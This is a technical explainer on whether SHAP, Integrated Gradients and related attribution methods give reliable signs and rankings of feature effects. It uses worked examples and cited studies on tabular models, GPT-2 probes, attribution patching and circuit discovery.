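2. The average sizes of these values are 0.97 for X₁ and 0.40 for X₂, so X₁ ranks first by a wide margin.
3. The slope for X₁ in the best-fitting line depends on the average of X₁ times f. Every positive value of X₁ has an equally likely negative twin with the same square, so the products cancel and the slope is 0. The slope for X₂ is 0.5.

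X₁ behaves like temperature in the electricity example. Values of 2 and −2 both get a SHAP value of +3, but a small increase in X₁ raises the output at 2 and lowers it at −2.

The overall slope also depends on the data. For the same formula, the best-fitting slope would be +2 if the average of X₁ were 1 instead of 0, and −2 if the average were −1. Similarly, an electricity company could use one model for both Singapore and Norway and find a positive direction for temperature in Singapore and a negative one in Norway.

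### Features that reverse each other

A feature can also lack an overall direction because another feature reverses its effect. People hire more bikes on working days than on days off at 8 a.m., but fewer in mid-afternoon. The simplest model of this kind is f = X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

When only one of the two features is known, the expected output is still 0. It changes only when SHAP adds the second feature. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the product.

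| X₁ | X₂ | Output | SHAP for X₁ | SHAP for X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

For both features, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5, the mean signed value is 0, and the best-fitting straight line is flat. Unlike in the curved example, the value of X₁ doesn't determine the direction of its effect, because X₁ = +1 raises the output in one row and lowers it in another.

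### What happens when signed scores are averaged

A feature can have a direction even if its mean signed SHAP value is near zero. In a linear model, according to *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, this mean equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average in the explained cases and its average in the background data used as the baseline. If both sets come from the same population, that difference is close to zero whatever the weight.

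Suppose every extra $100 of monthly debt payments adds 2 points to a refusal score. If the applicants in a sample pay on average $10 a month more than the background group, the mean signed SHAP value is +0.2. If they pay $10 less, it is −0.2. The sign depends on who is in the sample, even though higher payments raise the score for everyone.

The share of cases in which a feature has its more common sign, which the same paper reports, is also a poor guide to whether the feature has a direction. The curved model shows why:

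| | X₁ (curved) | X₂ (straight) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Mean signed SHAP value | 0 | 0 |
| Cases with the more common contribution sign | 68% | 50% |
| Cases with the more common slope sign | 50% | 100% |

The output always rises as X₂ increases, yet X₂'s contributions are evenly split between positive and negative because half of its values are below average. X₁ has no overall direction, but 68% of its contributions are negative because most of its values are close to zero. Someone who judged direction by the third row would therefore wrongly choose X₁ as the feature with a consistent direction. The last row correctly identifies X₂ because it counts the signs of the slopes.

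### Adding direction to a ranking

The φ-table, which Kim and colleagues propose, adds direction to a SHAP ranking and leaves room for features that have none. An analyst builds it in five steps:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top few.
2. Fit a straight-line model to the original model's predictions, using only those features and measuring everything in standard deviations.
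3. Report each feature's coefficient with a 95% confidence interval, and label the direction ambiguous if the interval includes zero.
4. Refit the line to resampled data and score how stable each coefficient is, with 1 as the maximum.
5. Report the fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the original model's predictions that the line reproduces.

For the curved model, the coefficient for X₁ would be close to zero and the fidelity would be only 11%, a clear sign that a straight line misses most of what the model does.

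Kim and colleagues give an example in which a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts house prices in California:

| Feature | SHAP importance | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 | Positive |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 | Ambiguous |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 | Negative |
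| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.979 | Negative |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.968 | Positive |

Average occupancy, the number of people per household, ranks second but has no clear direction. Latitude and longitude rank lower and have large, stable coefficients.

Occupancy could be labeled "ambiguous" even if prices fell steadily as it rose across nearly all ordinary areas. The census data include a few areas with recorded averages of more than 100 people per household, and such extreme values can greatly change the slope of a fitted straight line. The standard error for occupancy is three to eight times as large as those of the other features, which is consistent with this explanation. An analyst should plot the effect before concluding that it has no direction.

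Kim and colleagues tested the table on artificial data, where they knew which features had a direction. The data contained two linear effects, a symmetric curve, an interacting pair, and some correlated and irrelevant features, and the researchers repeated the test 100 times. The table always gave the right sign for the linear effects. About 7% of the time, it gave a strong direction to features that had none. About 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction, although this figure depends on how many such features they included.

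On seven real datasets, the share of top features with an ambiguous direction ranged from zero (aircraft wing noise and power plant output) to 36% (bike hire). Bike hire also had the lowest fidelity, at 40%. So global signs are a reasonable summary for some models, and the table helps identify which.

The confidence interval can mislead, however, because it measures uncertainty about an average, not how much individual cases differ. If X₂ in the product model is +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, the slope for X₁ is too, and it averages +0.4. With enough data, the coefficient is stable, its interval is narrow, and the table lists X₁ as "positive", which is wrong for 30% of cases. Fidelity would be only 16% here, but it could be high in a larger model with many straight effects, and it wouldn't show which feature was the problem.

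The sign of a coefficient is also hard to interpret when features are correlated, because it describes a change in one feature with the others held fixed, which may be impossible. In an example about heating buildings, surface area and compactness both have negative coefficients in the table. But a building with more surface area for its volume is less compact, so a change in shape that raises the prediction through one feature lowers it through the other.

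### Plotting the effect against the value

A partial dependence plot can show a curve that no single sign could describe. To make one, an analyst sets a feature to one value in every case, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. For X₁ in the curved model, the plot is U-shaped, with the output falling until X₁ reaches zero and then rising.

For the product model, the same plot is a flat line at zero because, at each value of X₁, the cases with X₂ = +1 cancel those with X₂ = −1. X₁ matters to the model, but the plot makes it look irrelevant. *Effector* (2024), which describes a Python package for such plots, warns that average curves can hide different local behaviour when features interact. The package therefore also scores each curve's heterogeneity, which is how much local behaviour differs from the average.

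A SHAP dependence plot, which has one dot per case, would reveal the conflict. At X₁ = +1, half of the dots would be at +0.5 and half at −0.5. The analyst would still have to find out which other feature separates the two groups. Colouring the dots by X₂ would show that it is X₂, but in a model with 50 features, the analyst would have to know which feature to try.

### Splitting the data into regions

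*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that searches for the separating feature automatically. The method is based on the observation that common measures of importance differ in how much of an interaction they count. Partial dependence counts none of it, SHAP divides it evenly among the features involved, and permutation importance, which replaces a feature's values with others from the data, counts all of it. Under the paper's definitions, which use squared effects, the importance of X₁ in the product model is 0, 0.25 and 1 respectively. In a model without interactions, the three measures would agree.

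The FD-Trees method divides the data with a decision tree. It tries splitting the cases at different values of each candidate feature, keeps the split that leaves the weakest interactions, and repeats this within each resulting region. The analyst then explains each final region separately, using only cases from that region as the baseline.

For the product model, one split on X₂ is enough to give X₁ a clear direction in each region. The model is X₁ where X₂ = +1 and −X₁ where X₂ = −1, so the slope is positive in the first region and negative in the second. X₂ has no importance in either region because it no longer varies, although it determines the direction of X₁'s effect. The regional rankings would therefore be misleading without the tree, and Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting both.

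FD-Trees were tested on six datasets with 60 models. Restricting explanations to smaller regions makes them agree better almost automatically, because predictions vary less within a region and all the scores shrink. To account for this, FD-Trees were compared with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the predictions. FD-Trees reduced disagreement more than either, even though the ordinary trees shrank the scores the most.

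In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, every FD-Tree grown on a random forest first split married people from unmarried people. Young people in both groups tended to get negative scores for age, and the scores were more negative for those who were married. Among older people, the scores turned negative for married people but stayed positive for unmarried people, so a single sign for old age would have been wrong for one group.

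The bike-hire data are a real example of the pattern in the product model. Permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree split on it first. But time of day still had no single direction within the resulting regions, because demand on working days peaks at both rush hours and falls in between.

FD-Trees split the data into regions to remove interactions, so they would not split a model that only adds up separate effects. They would leave the curved model whole, and X₁ would still have no single direction. Splitting at X₁ = 0 would produce one half where the curve falls and one where it rises, but a plot already shows this.

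Gradual interactions are also harder to remove than abrupt ones. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) generalises FD-Trees and warns that smoothly varying effects may require many regions. On the bike-hire data, a single split left 26% to 30% of the disagreement between the average curves and the curves for individual cases, depending on the type of model. Three levels of splitting left only 3% to 4%, but they can produce up to eight regions, each with a separate explanation, which is a lot to read.

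Getting the sign right may take fewer regions than removing the interaction completely. If X₂ in the product model could take any value, the slope for X₁ would equal X₂, so its size would vary from case to case. Removing the interaction would take infinitely many splits, but after a single split at X₂ = 0, the slope would have the same sign for every case in a region.

Regions that give one feature a clear direction may not do the same for another. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that an earlier method, REPID, creates a different set of regions for each feature. A single tree for all features is easier to read, but some features may still lack a clear direction within its regions.

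### Models with a guaranteed direction

A feature has a single direction throughout a model if increasing it, with everything else fixed, never lowers the output, or never raises it. The model is then monotone in that feature, meaning that its slope can be zero in places but never changes sign. Linear models are monotone in every feature, and developers can impose monotonicity on more complex models. For instance, a lender might require that another missed payment never improves a credit score.

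In a monotone model whose output rises with a feature, a value above the baseline should get a positive or zero score, and a value below it should get a negative or zero score. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) examines whether attribution methods respect such constraints. Integrated Gradients follows this rule because it multiplies the feature's difference from the baseline by an average slope that can't be negative. Baseline Shapley, a version of SHAP that uses one baseline input, also follows it because switching the feature to a higher value can't lower the output at any step.

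Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a stricter requirement called demand monotonicity. If a model's output never falls as a feature increases, the feature's score shouldn't fall either. Baseline Shapley satisfies this, but Integrated Gradients doesn't. Chen illustrates the failure with the function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) and a baseline of zero. Here are the scores for x₁ when x₂ = 1:

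| x₁ | Output | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The Integrated Gradients score is always positive, as it should be, but it shrinks as x₁ grows. An analyst who plotted it against x₁ would see a falling line and might conclude that x₁ lowers the output.

Correlated features can reverse the sign of a conditional SHAP score, as the credit-card example showed, and can also make the score move in the wrong direction as a feature increases. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is 100x + y, and three cases are equally likely: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output but lowers y's conditional score from about +16.1 to −7.9, because y = 1, taken alone, makes x = 0 more likely. The marginal SHAP score correctly rises from −0.67 to +0.33.

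Chen also tried the methods on credit data, where each additional late payment should raise the predicted risk of default. For one borrower, adding another payment that was 30 to 59 days late lowered an ordinary neural network's prediction by 0.015. Yet both methods gave the feature a positive score, and the Baseline Shapley score increased. The scores weren't wrong, since they compared the borrower with someone who had no late payments, while the model's error was in its response to one more late payment. To check a constraint like this, a lender therefore has to change the feature and rerun the model instead of relying on the signs of the contributions.

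A model with the constraints built in was about as accurate as the ordinary network, so in this case the lender could have guaranteed the direction with little loss of accuracy. All its late-payment scores had the right sign on average, but Baseline Shapley still put some of them in the wrong order. The constraints made a payment at least 90 days late count for more than one 60 to 89 days late. For a borrower with two of the first kind and one of the second, Baseline Shapley gave each of the more serious late payments a smaller average score than the less serious one. Integrated Gradients kept them in the right order, but neither method satisfied all of Chen's requirements.

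### Signs for single predictions

The curved and product models are good arguments against giving each feature one sign for a whole dataset, but not against giving it a sign for a single prediction. Every row of the product table has definite signs. When X₁ = +1 and X₂ = −1, the feature X₁ contributes −0.5, and lowering X₁ to −1 would raise the output. An electricity company can likewise tell a customer that cold weather increased the January bill, even if it can't say whether temperature raises bills in general.

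Averaging loses information about direction. In tests on a language model, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that individual SHAP values predicted direction better than averaged ones. Someone who prefers rankings can reasonably leave signs off a global bar chart, but this doesn't justify leaving them off an explanation given to a customer.

Cancellation can also occur within a single prediction. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a SHAP value of zero doesn't mean that a feature contributed nothing, because SHAP averages the feature's effects, and positive and negative effects can cancel. Take the model x₁x₂ − 0.5x₁, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Adding x₁ first lowers the output by 0.5, and adding it after x₂ raises the output by 0.5, so its SHAP value is 0. Yet setting x₁ back to zero would cut the output from 0.5 to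 0, so an analyst who dropped x₁ from the explanation because of its score would omit a feature that the whole output depends on.

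## Whether signs and rankings predict what the model does

People often use an attribution to predict what a model would do with a different input. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the approval score, or a hospital may want to know whether its X-ray model would give the same answer without the watermark in the corner. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at such predictions.

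### A theorem about complete and linear methods

The theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, although the proof covers only the marginal version of SHAP. When a model adds up separate effects, the two properties determine the attribution completely. It equals the feature's effect at its present value minus its average effect over the baseline, so the slope at the present value doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues use this to construct misleading models:

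1. Choose any behaviour near the feature's present value, such as a rising line.
2. Choose any attribution.
3. Keep the model as it is near the present value, and tilt it further away until its average output over the baseline produces the chosen attribution.

For example, suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is an income of zero. Two models give these approval scores, with straight lines between the points:

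| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 |
| $40,000 | 30 | 50 |
| $50,000 | 40 | 40 |
| $60,000 | 50 | 30 |

Both models give income an attribution of 40 − 20 = +20. But earning more would raise the applicant's score in Model A and lower it in Model B. If Model A's score for someone with no income were 60 instead of 20, the attribution would be −20, even though the model's scores near $50,000 would be the same.

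To predict from an attribution, the applicant needs a rule such as "a positive score means that earning more would help". Bilodeau and colleagues call the rule's worst-case accuracy on rising models its specificity and its worst-case accuracy on falling models its sensitivity. They prove that the two add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives one half for each, so no rule can guarantee a higher total than random guessing.

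The theorem applies only if some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the applicant asks about and the class of models is flexible enough to include bent lines like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks can represent such lines. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it shows that misleading models exist but not that training often produces them. A lender could rule out Model B by building a model in which a higher income never lowers the score.

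The same construction can give a score of zero to a feature that the model responds to. Bilodeau and colleagues object to a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), which took SHAP values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that study, because its proof requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The inference is still unsafe, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

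### How often the signs differ in a simple model

Bilodeau and colleagues also examine a family of models too simple for the theorem to cover. One is f(x) = ax² − x, evaluated at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability.

1. Over the baseline, x averages 0 and x² averages 0.64, so the average output is 0.64a.
2. The output at x = 1 is a − 1, so the attribution is (a − 1) − 0.64a = **0.36a − 1**.
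3. The slope at x = 1 is **2a − 1**.
4. The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a is above 2.78. Between these values, which cover about 31% of models, the signs differ.

When a = 1, for instance, the attribution is −0.64 but the slope is +1, so it would be wrong to infer from the negative attribution that increasing x lowers the output.

In a linear model, the two signs conflict only when the feature is below its baseline. Here x is above both baseline values, but the signs conflict because the model is nonlinear. The output falls and then rises between −0.8 and 1, so the slope at the end of the path doesn't show the overall change.

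The paper proves that the signs differ for between 25% and 50% of models in this family, including those with higher powers of x. The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, which the formal statement omits, and the result depends heavily on this condition. With a single baseline of 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs differ for only about 2% of models. The curve is nearly straight between 0.8 and 1, so a contribution measured over that interval is a good guide to the slope. With a single baseline of −0.8, the signs differ for 31% of models.

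### Tests on eight datasets

Trained networks might be more predictable than the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three collections of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases per network. They then changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and asked two questions:

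- **Recourse:** does the output tend to be higher when the feature increases than when it decreases? They predicted the answer from the signed attribution.
- **Spurious features:** does changing the feature make the output vary unusually widely, by more than about 80% of such changes do? They predicted the answer from the magnitude alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both questions for almost every dataset, so relying on magnitudes alone doesn't avoid the problem.

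But the magnitude test has the same mismatch as the signed one, because a feature close to its baseline can get a tiny contribution even if the model is very sensitive to it. The result is good evidence against using these rankings to find sensitive features, but it provides little evidence about how well they identify the features that moved a prediction away from the baseline. Deletion tests come closer to measuring that.

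Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was zero, which was the mean in the tabular data. A feature can be below its mean but not below its minimum, so with the minimum baseline, its contribution always has the same sign as the average slope along the path.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but on images the gradient was no better than the other methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change, while complete and linear methods may still fail. Perhaps the slope changed too quickly on images for its value at one point to predict the effect of even a 10% change.

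### Asking the model directly

One reply to the theorem is that nobody should read a contribution as a slope. In the polynomial example, the attribution of −0.64 is correct as a contribution, because replacing x = 1 with the baseline values raises the output from 0 to an average of 0.64. Sarpong and Commey list misreadings that appear in published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. They write that no standard method supports this claim without strong extra assumptions. That is correct for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but the gradient does support the claim in a linear model.

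The reply limits what the theorem shows about these methods, but it doesn't help the applicant who wants to know what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering that question by running the model again. To find out whether another $5,000 of income would help, the bank can add it to the application and see how the score changes. This takes one extra run and gives the size and direction of the effect.

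Checking that no change within a range would matter takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values of the feature and reporting that it matters if any of them changes the output enough. The test never raises a false alarm, and its probability of detecting a feature that matters is

**1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ**

Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the range of the feature, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each try has a 40% chance of success, so five tries have a 92% chance of at least one success. If ten features can change together, as with ten pixels of a watermark, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000.

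SHAP can require even more computation. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated SHAP using 500 feature combinations and 100 background cases, or about 50,000 model evaluations per explanation.

Direct querying can't replace every attribution. It requires access to the model, and someone must decide which changes are realistic. It also doesn't show how much each feature contributed to a refusal, which attributions are meant to do.

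### Size and direction inside GPT-2

Attributions can also describe what happens inside a model, where researchers can change its parts and measure the results. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored size and direction separately for features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A sparse autoencoder split the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, each ideally representing one idea.

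Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They kept the 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They increased the activity of each feature and measured the change in the gap between GPT-2's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They repeated the comparison with a small neural network as the probe.

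The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and the measured effects, averaged over 2,000 sentences. The first column of numbers compares magnitudes, and the second compares signed values.

| Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
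| Integrated Gradients, neural network probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP partly predicted the size of the effects and the linear probe's weights partly predicted their direction, but neither predicted both. Only the four correlations above 0.25 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The three attribution methods tested on the neural network agreed far better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects.

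In the linear case, the sign of an averaged SHAP value is mostly due to chance, because the explained sentences and the 100 background sentences come from the same collection of reviews. The same was true of the debt payments averaged over a sample of applicants. A feature active in 5% of sentences would appear in about five of the background sentences, and whether it appeared in three or seven could decide the sign. A weight is a slope, and increasing a feature's activity tests that slope, so it isn't surprising that the weights predicted direction better.

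SHAP's success at predicting size may also be partly an artefact. Features with higher typical activity tend to get larger SHAP values, and Xie and Al-Moubayed increased those features by more. The weights don't include typical activity, which could be why they predicted size poorly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a stricter check, repeating the tests on ten random draws of 20 features each. After correction for multiple testing across all the tests, none of the 80 for the linear probe or the 70 for the neural network was significant. With only 20 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even before that correction, so the check would usually miss real but moderate effects. The average correlations for the linear probe still showed the same pattern, at 0.264 for size and −0.022 for direction with SHAP, and 0.140 for size and 0.320 for direction with the weights. But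 all ten draws came from the same 116 features, so they aren't ten independent confirmations.

### Averages against single sentences

Xie and Al-Moubayed next compared the averaged SHAP values with values calculated for each of 100 sentences. This time they removed features instead of strengthening them. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, so the fairest comparison uses only the features active in each sentence:

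| Probe | What the scores predict | SHAP for the sentence | Averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network | Size | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Neural network | Direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

The averages predicted size at least as well as the values for individual sentences did, but the individual values predicted direction better in about nine out of ten sentences. Most features are inactive in most sentences, so an active feature is usually above its background average, and its contribution has the same sign as its weight. Averaging over thousands of sentences loses that information because the feature is inactive in most of them.

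The gap in direction is probably less impressive than it looks. Each feature has the same averaged score in all 100 sentences, so if its sign is wrong by chance, the error is counted every time the feature appears. The correlations for the individual values are a better guide to how well SHAP predicted direction, and they are weak, at 0.144 and 0.094.

Some of the weakness may come from the measurement. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked it with edits that should have a known effect. They deleted the only positive or negative word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to others. The measure, the gap between "wonderful" and "awful", moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. Because it was wrong in about a quarter of these clear cases, it will also understate how well any attribution predicts direction.

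Xie and Al-Moubayed then tested whether SHAP could identify the features whose activity had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but 0.520 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. So if an analyst deletes a word and SHAP finds no important feature, the word may still have affected the model.

In addition, SHAP was explaining the probe, while the measurements were of GPT-2. A feature could help the probe recognise a positive review without affecting the next word that GPT-2 predicts. The low correlations show that these scores are a poor guide to GPT-2's behaviour, but SHAP may still have described the probe correctly.

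### Estimated and measured effects of a model's parts

Attribution patching allows a closer comparison because its scores are meant to predict the results of a particular measurement, activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name, then copy one component's activity from one run into the other and record how the output changes. This is slow for a model with many components, so attribution patching estimates every effect at once by multiplying each component's gradient by the difference in its activity between the two runs. It is a form of gradient times input with the other run as the baseline.

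Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. If δ is the change in a component's activity and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then

**actual effect ≈ gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ**

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score, which is low for trustworthy estimates. The polynomial x² − x shows how it works, starting from x = 1, where the slope is +1:

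| New value of x | Estimate | Second term | Actual change | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.20 | +0.04 | −0.16 | 0.2 |
| −0.8 | −1.80 | +3.24 | +1.44 | 1.8 |

For the small change, the estimate has the right sign and nearly the right size. For the large change, it has the wrong sign, and a ranking by magnitude would not reveal the mistake because it would show only that the effect is large. If the second term accounts for nearly all of the error, the sign can be wrong only when the reliability score is above 1.

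Adding the second term makes the estimates more accurate, but a large change may need several smaller steps. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest effects, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. In GPT-2, a five-step correction cut the average error from 18.1% to 3.0% of the range of effects. In Pythia-410M, a single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

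Curvature can also distort a ranking without changing a sign. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest measured effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score of 1.32 flagged it for correction, which moved it up to 12th.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the size of these errors helps in choosing which components to measure when only a few can be measured, but that correcting the remaining estimates also requires knowing whether they are too high or too low. Many errors on a single prompt had the same sign, so a few exact measurements could be used to correct the rest. This lowered the error by up to 26%.

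Signed estimates can be very accurate. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), signed attributions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with measured patching effects for mathematical outputs and 0.93 for outputs about health. But this accuracy may not carry over to another model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots. For GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation with measured effects was 0.97. For π0.5, attribution patching predicted that one type of alteration, which the paper calls directional, would have the largest positive effect, but its measured effect was negative.

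Common measures of accuracy don't isolate sign errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the average absolute error and the correlation between estimated and measured effects. The correlation can be high even when many signs are wrong, and the average error doesn't show whether the signs or only the sizes were wrong. Researchers could easily also report the share of correct signs among the largest effects.

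### When the estimate answers a different question

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, shows how much an attribution's accuracy depends on whether it matches the intervention being measured. He used networks modelled on the fruit fly's visual system. These networks have 604 types of connection, few enough to test each one. In the main test, he replaced a connection's signal with its average from other films. He then compared the measured effects with two sets of estimates, one designed for this replacement and one for setting the signal to zero.

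| Estimate | Correlation over all connections | Ability to pick out the top 20 | Share of the true top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for the average | 0.872 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Designed for zero | 0.126 | 0.933 | 49% |

In the middle column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mismatched estimates were nearly useless for predicting the full set of effects, but they still put about half of the 20 most important connections in their own top 20, compared with 3% by chance.

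This supports using attributions to make a shortlist even when the baseline isn't quite right, and comparing finer details only between methods that measure the same thing. But even the matched estimates left about a third of the top 20 off the shortlist.

### Choosing parts by sign or by magnitude

Researchers also use attributions to find a circuit, a small part of a network that can do a task on its own. They have to decide whether to include components that make the network worse at the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, use two scores because they consider both answers legitimate. Both scores start from faithfulness, which is 0 if the circuit performs like a network with every component disabled and 1 if it performs like the whole network:

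- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. It rewards methods that find helpful components, and higher is better.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** averages the distance between faithfulness and 1. It rewards methods that reproduce the network's behaviour, including its weaknesses, and 0 is best.

Suppose a network adds up four components with effects of +6, −5, +4 and +1, for a total of 6. A researcher can add them to the circuit in signed order or in order of magnitude:

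| Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: +6, +4, +1, −5 | 1, 1.67, 1.83, 1 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| Magnitude: +6, −5, +4, +1 | 1, 0.17, 0.83, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

*MIB* ranks connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, because each order gives the better result on its metric. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also uses absolute scores, because it aims for a complete explanation that includes harmful connections.

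But selecting by magnitude alone can produce a circuit that represents the network poorly, even for CMD. In the example, the circuit with the two largest components has a faithfulness of only 0.17. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that selecting by magnitude can include too many connections with negative scores. They tried reserving part of each circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores and filling the rest by magnitude.

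In validation tests, this use of signs lowered the CMD for GPT-2 on the name task from 0.041 to 0.022. Across six combinations of model and task, however, it improved results for three and worsened them for three, even though Nikankin and colleagues had tuned the reserved share for each combination.

They had more success checking whether the signs were stable. When they recalculated the scores on ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of GPT-2's connections on the name task had positive scores in some resamples and negative scores in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the share was 6.5%. Filtering out connections with uncertain scores improved the CPR in all six validation comparisons. But it more than doubled the CMD for GPT-2, from 0.041 to 0.097, so the filter helps find what makes a network good at a task but doesn't necessarily help reproduce everything the network does.

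Adding up scores before choosing components can also hide important components. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that a component may have a positive effect at one position in a sentence and a negative effect at another. These effects can cancel when added, as signed scores can when averaged over many predictions.

### Effects that appear only in combination

Even exact signs and rankings for single components may not predict what happens when several components change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example from the attention mechanism. Two positions in a sentence each have an attention weight of 0.5 and carry the same information. If either one is removed, the other takes over its weight and the output stays the same. Only removing both changes the output. Each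 position has a measured effect of zero on its own, so it has no sign and ranks last, although the output depends on the pair.

The same problem appears in larger tests. When Dhawan ranked the fly network's connections by their true individual effects and kept only the top ones, he needed a median of 320 out of 604 to reproduce the behaviour he was studying. In *MIB*, measuring each connection's effect exactly gave a CMD of 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 on the name task, while an approximation based on Integrated Gradients gave 0.02. Mueller and colleagues note that the exact method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, so finding out what a group of connections does requires changing the whole group and running the model again.
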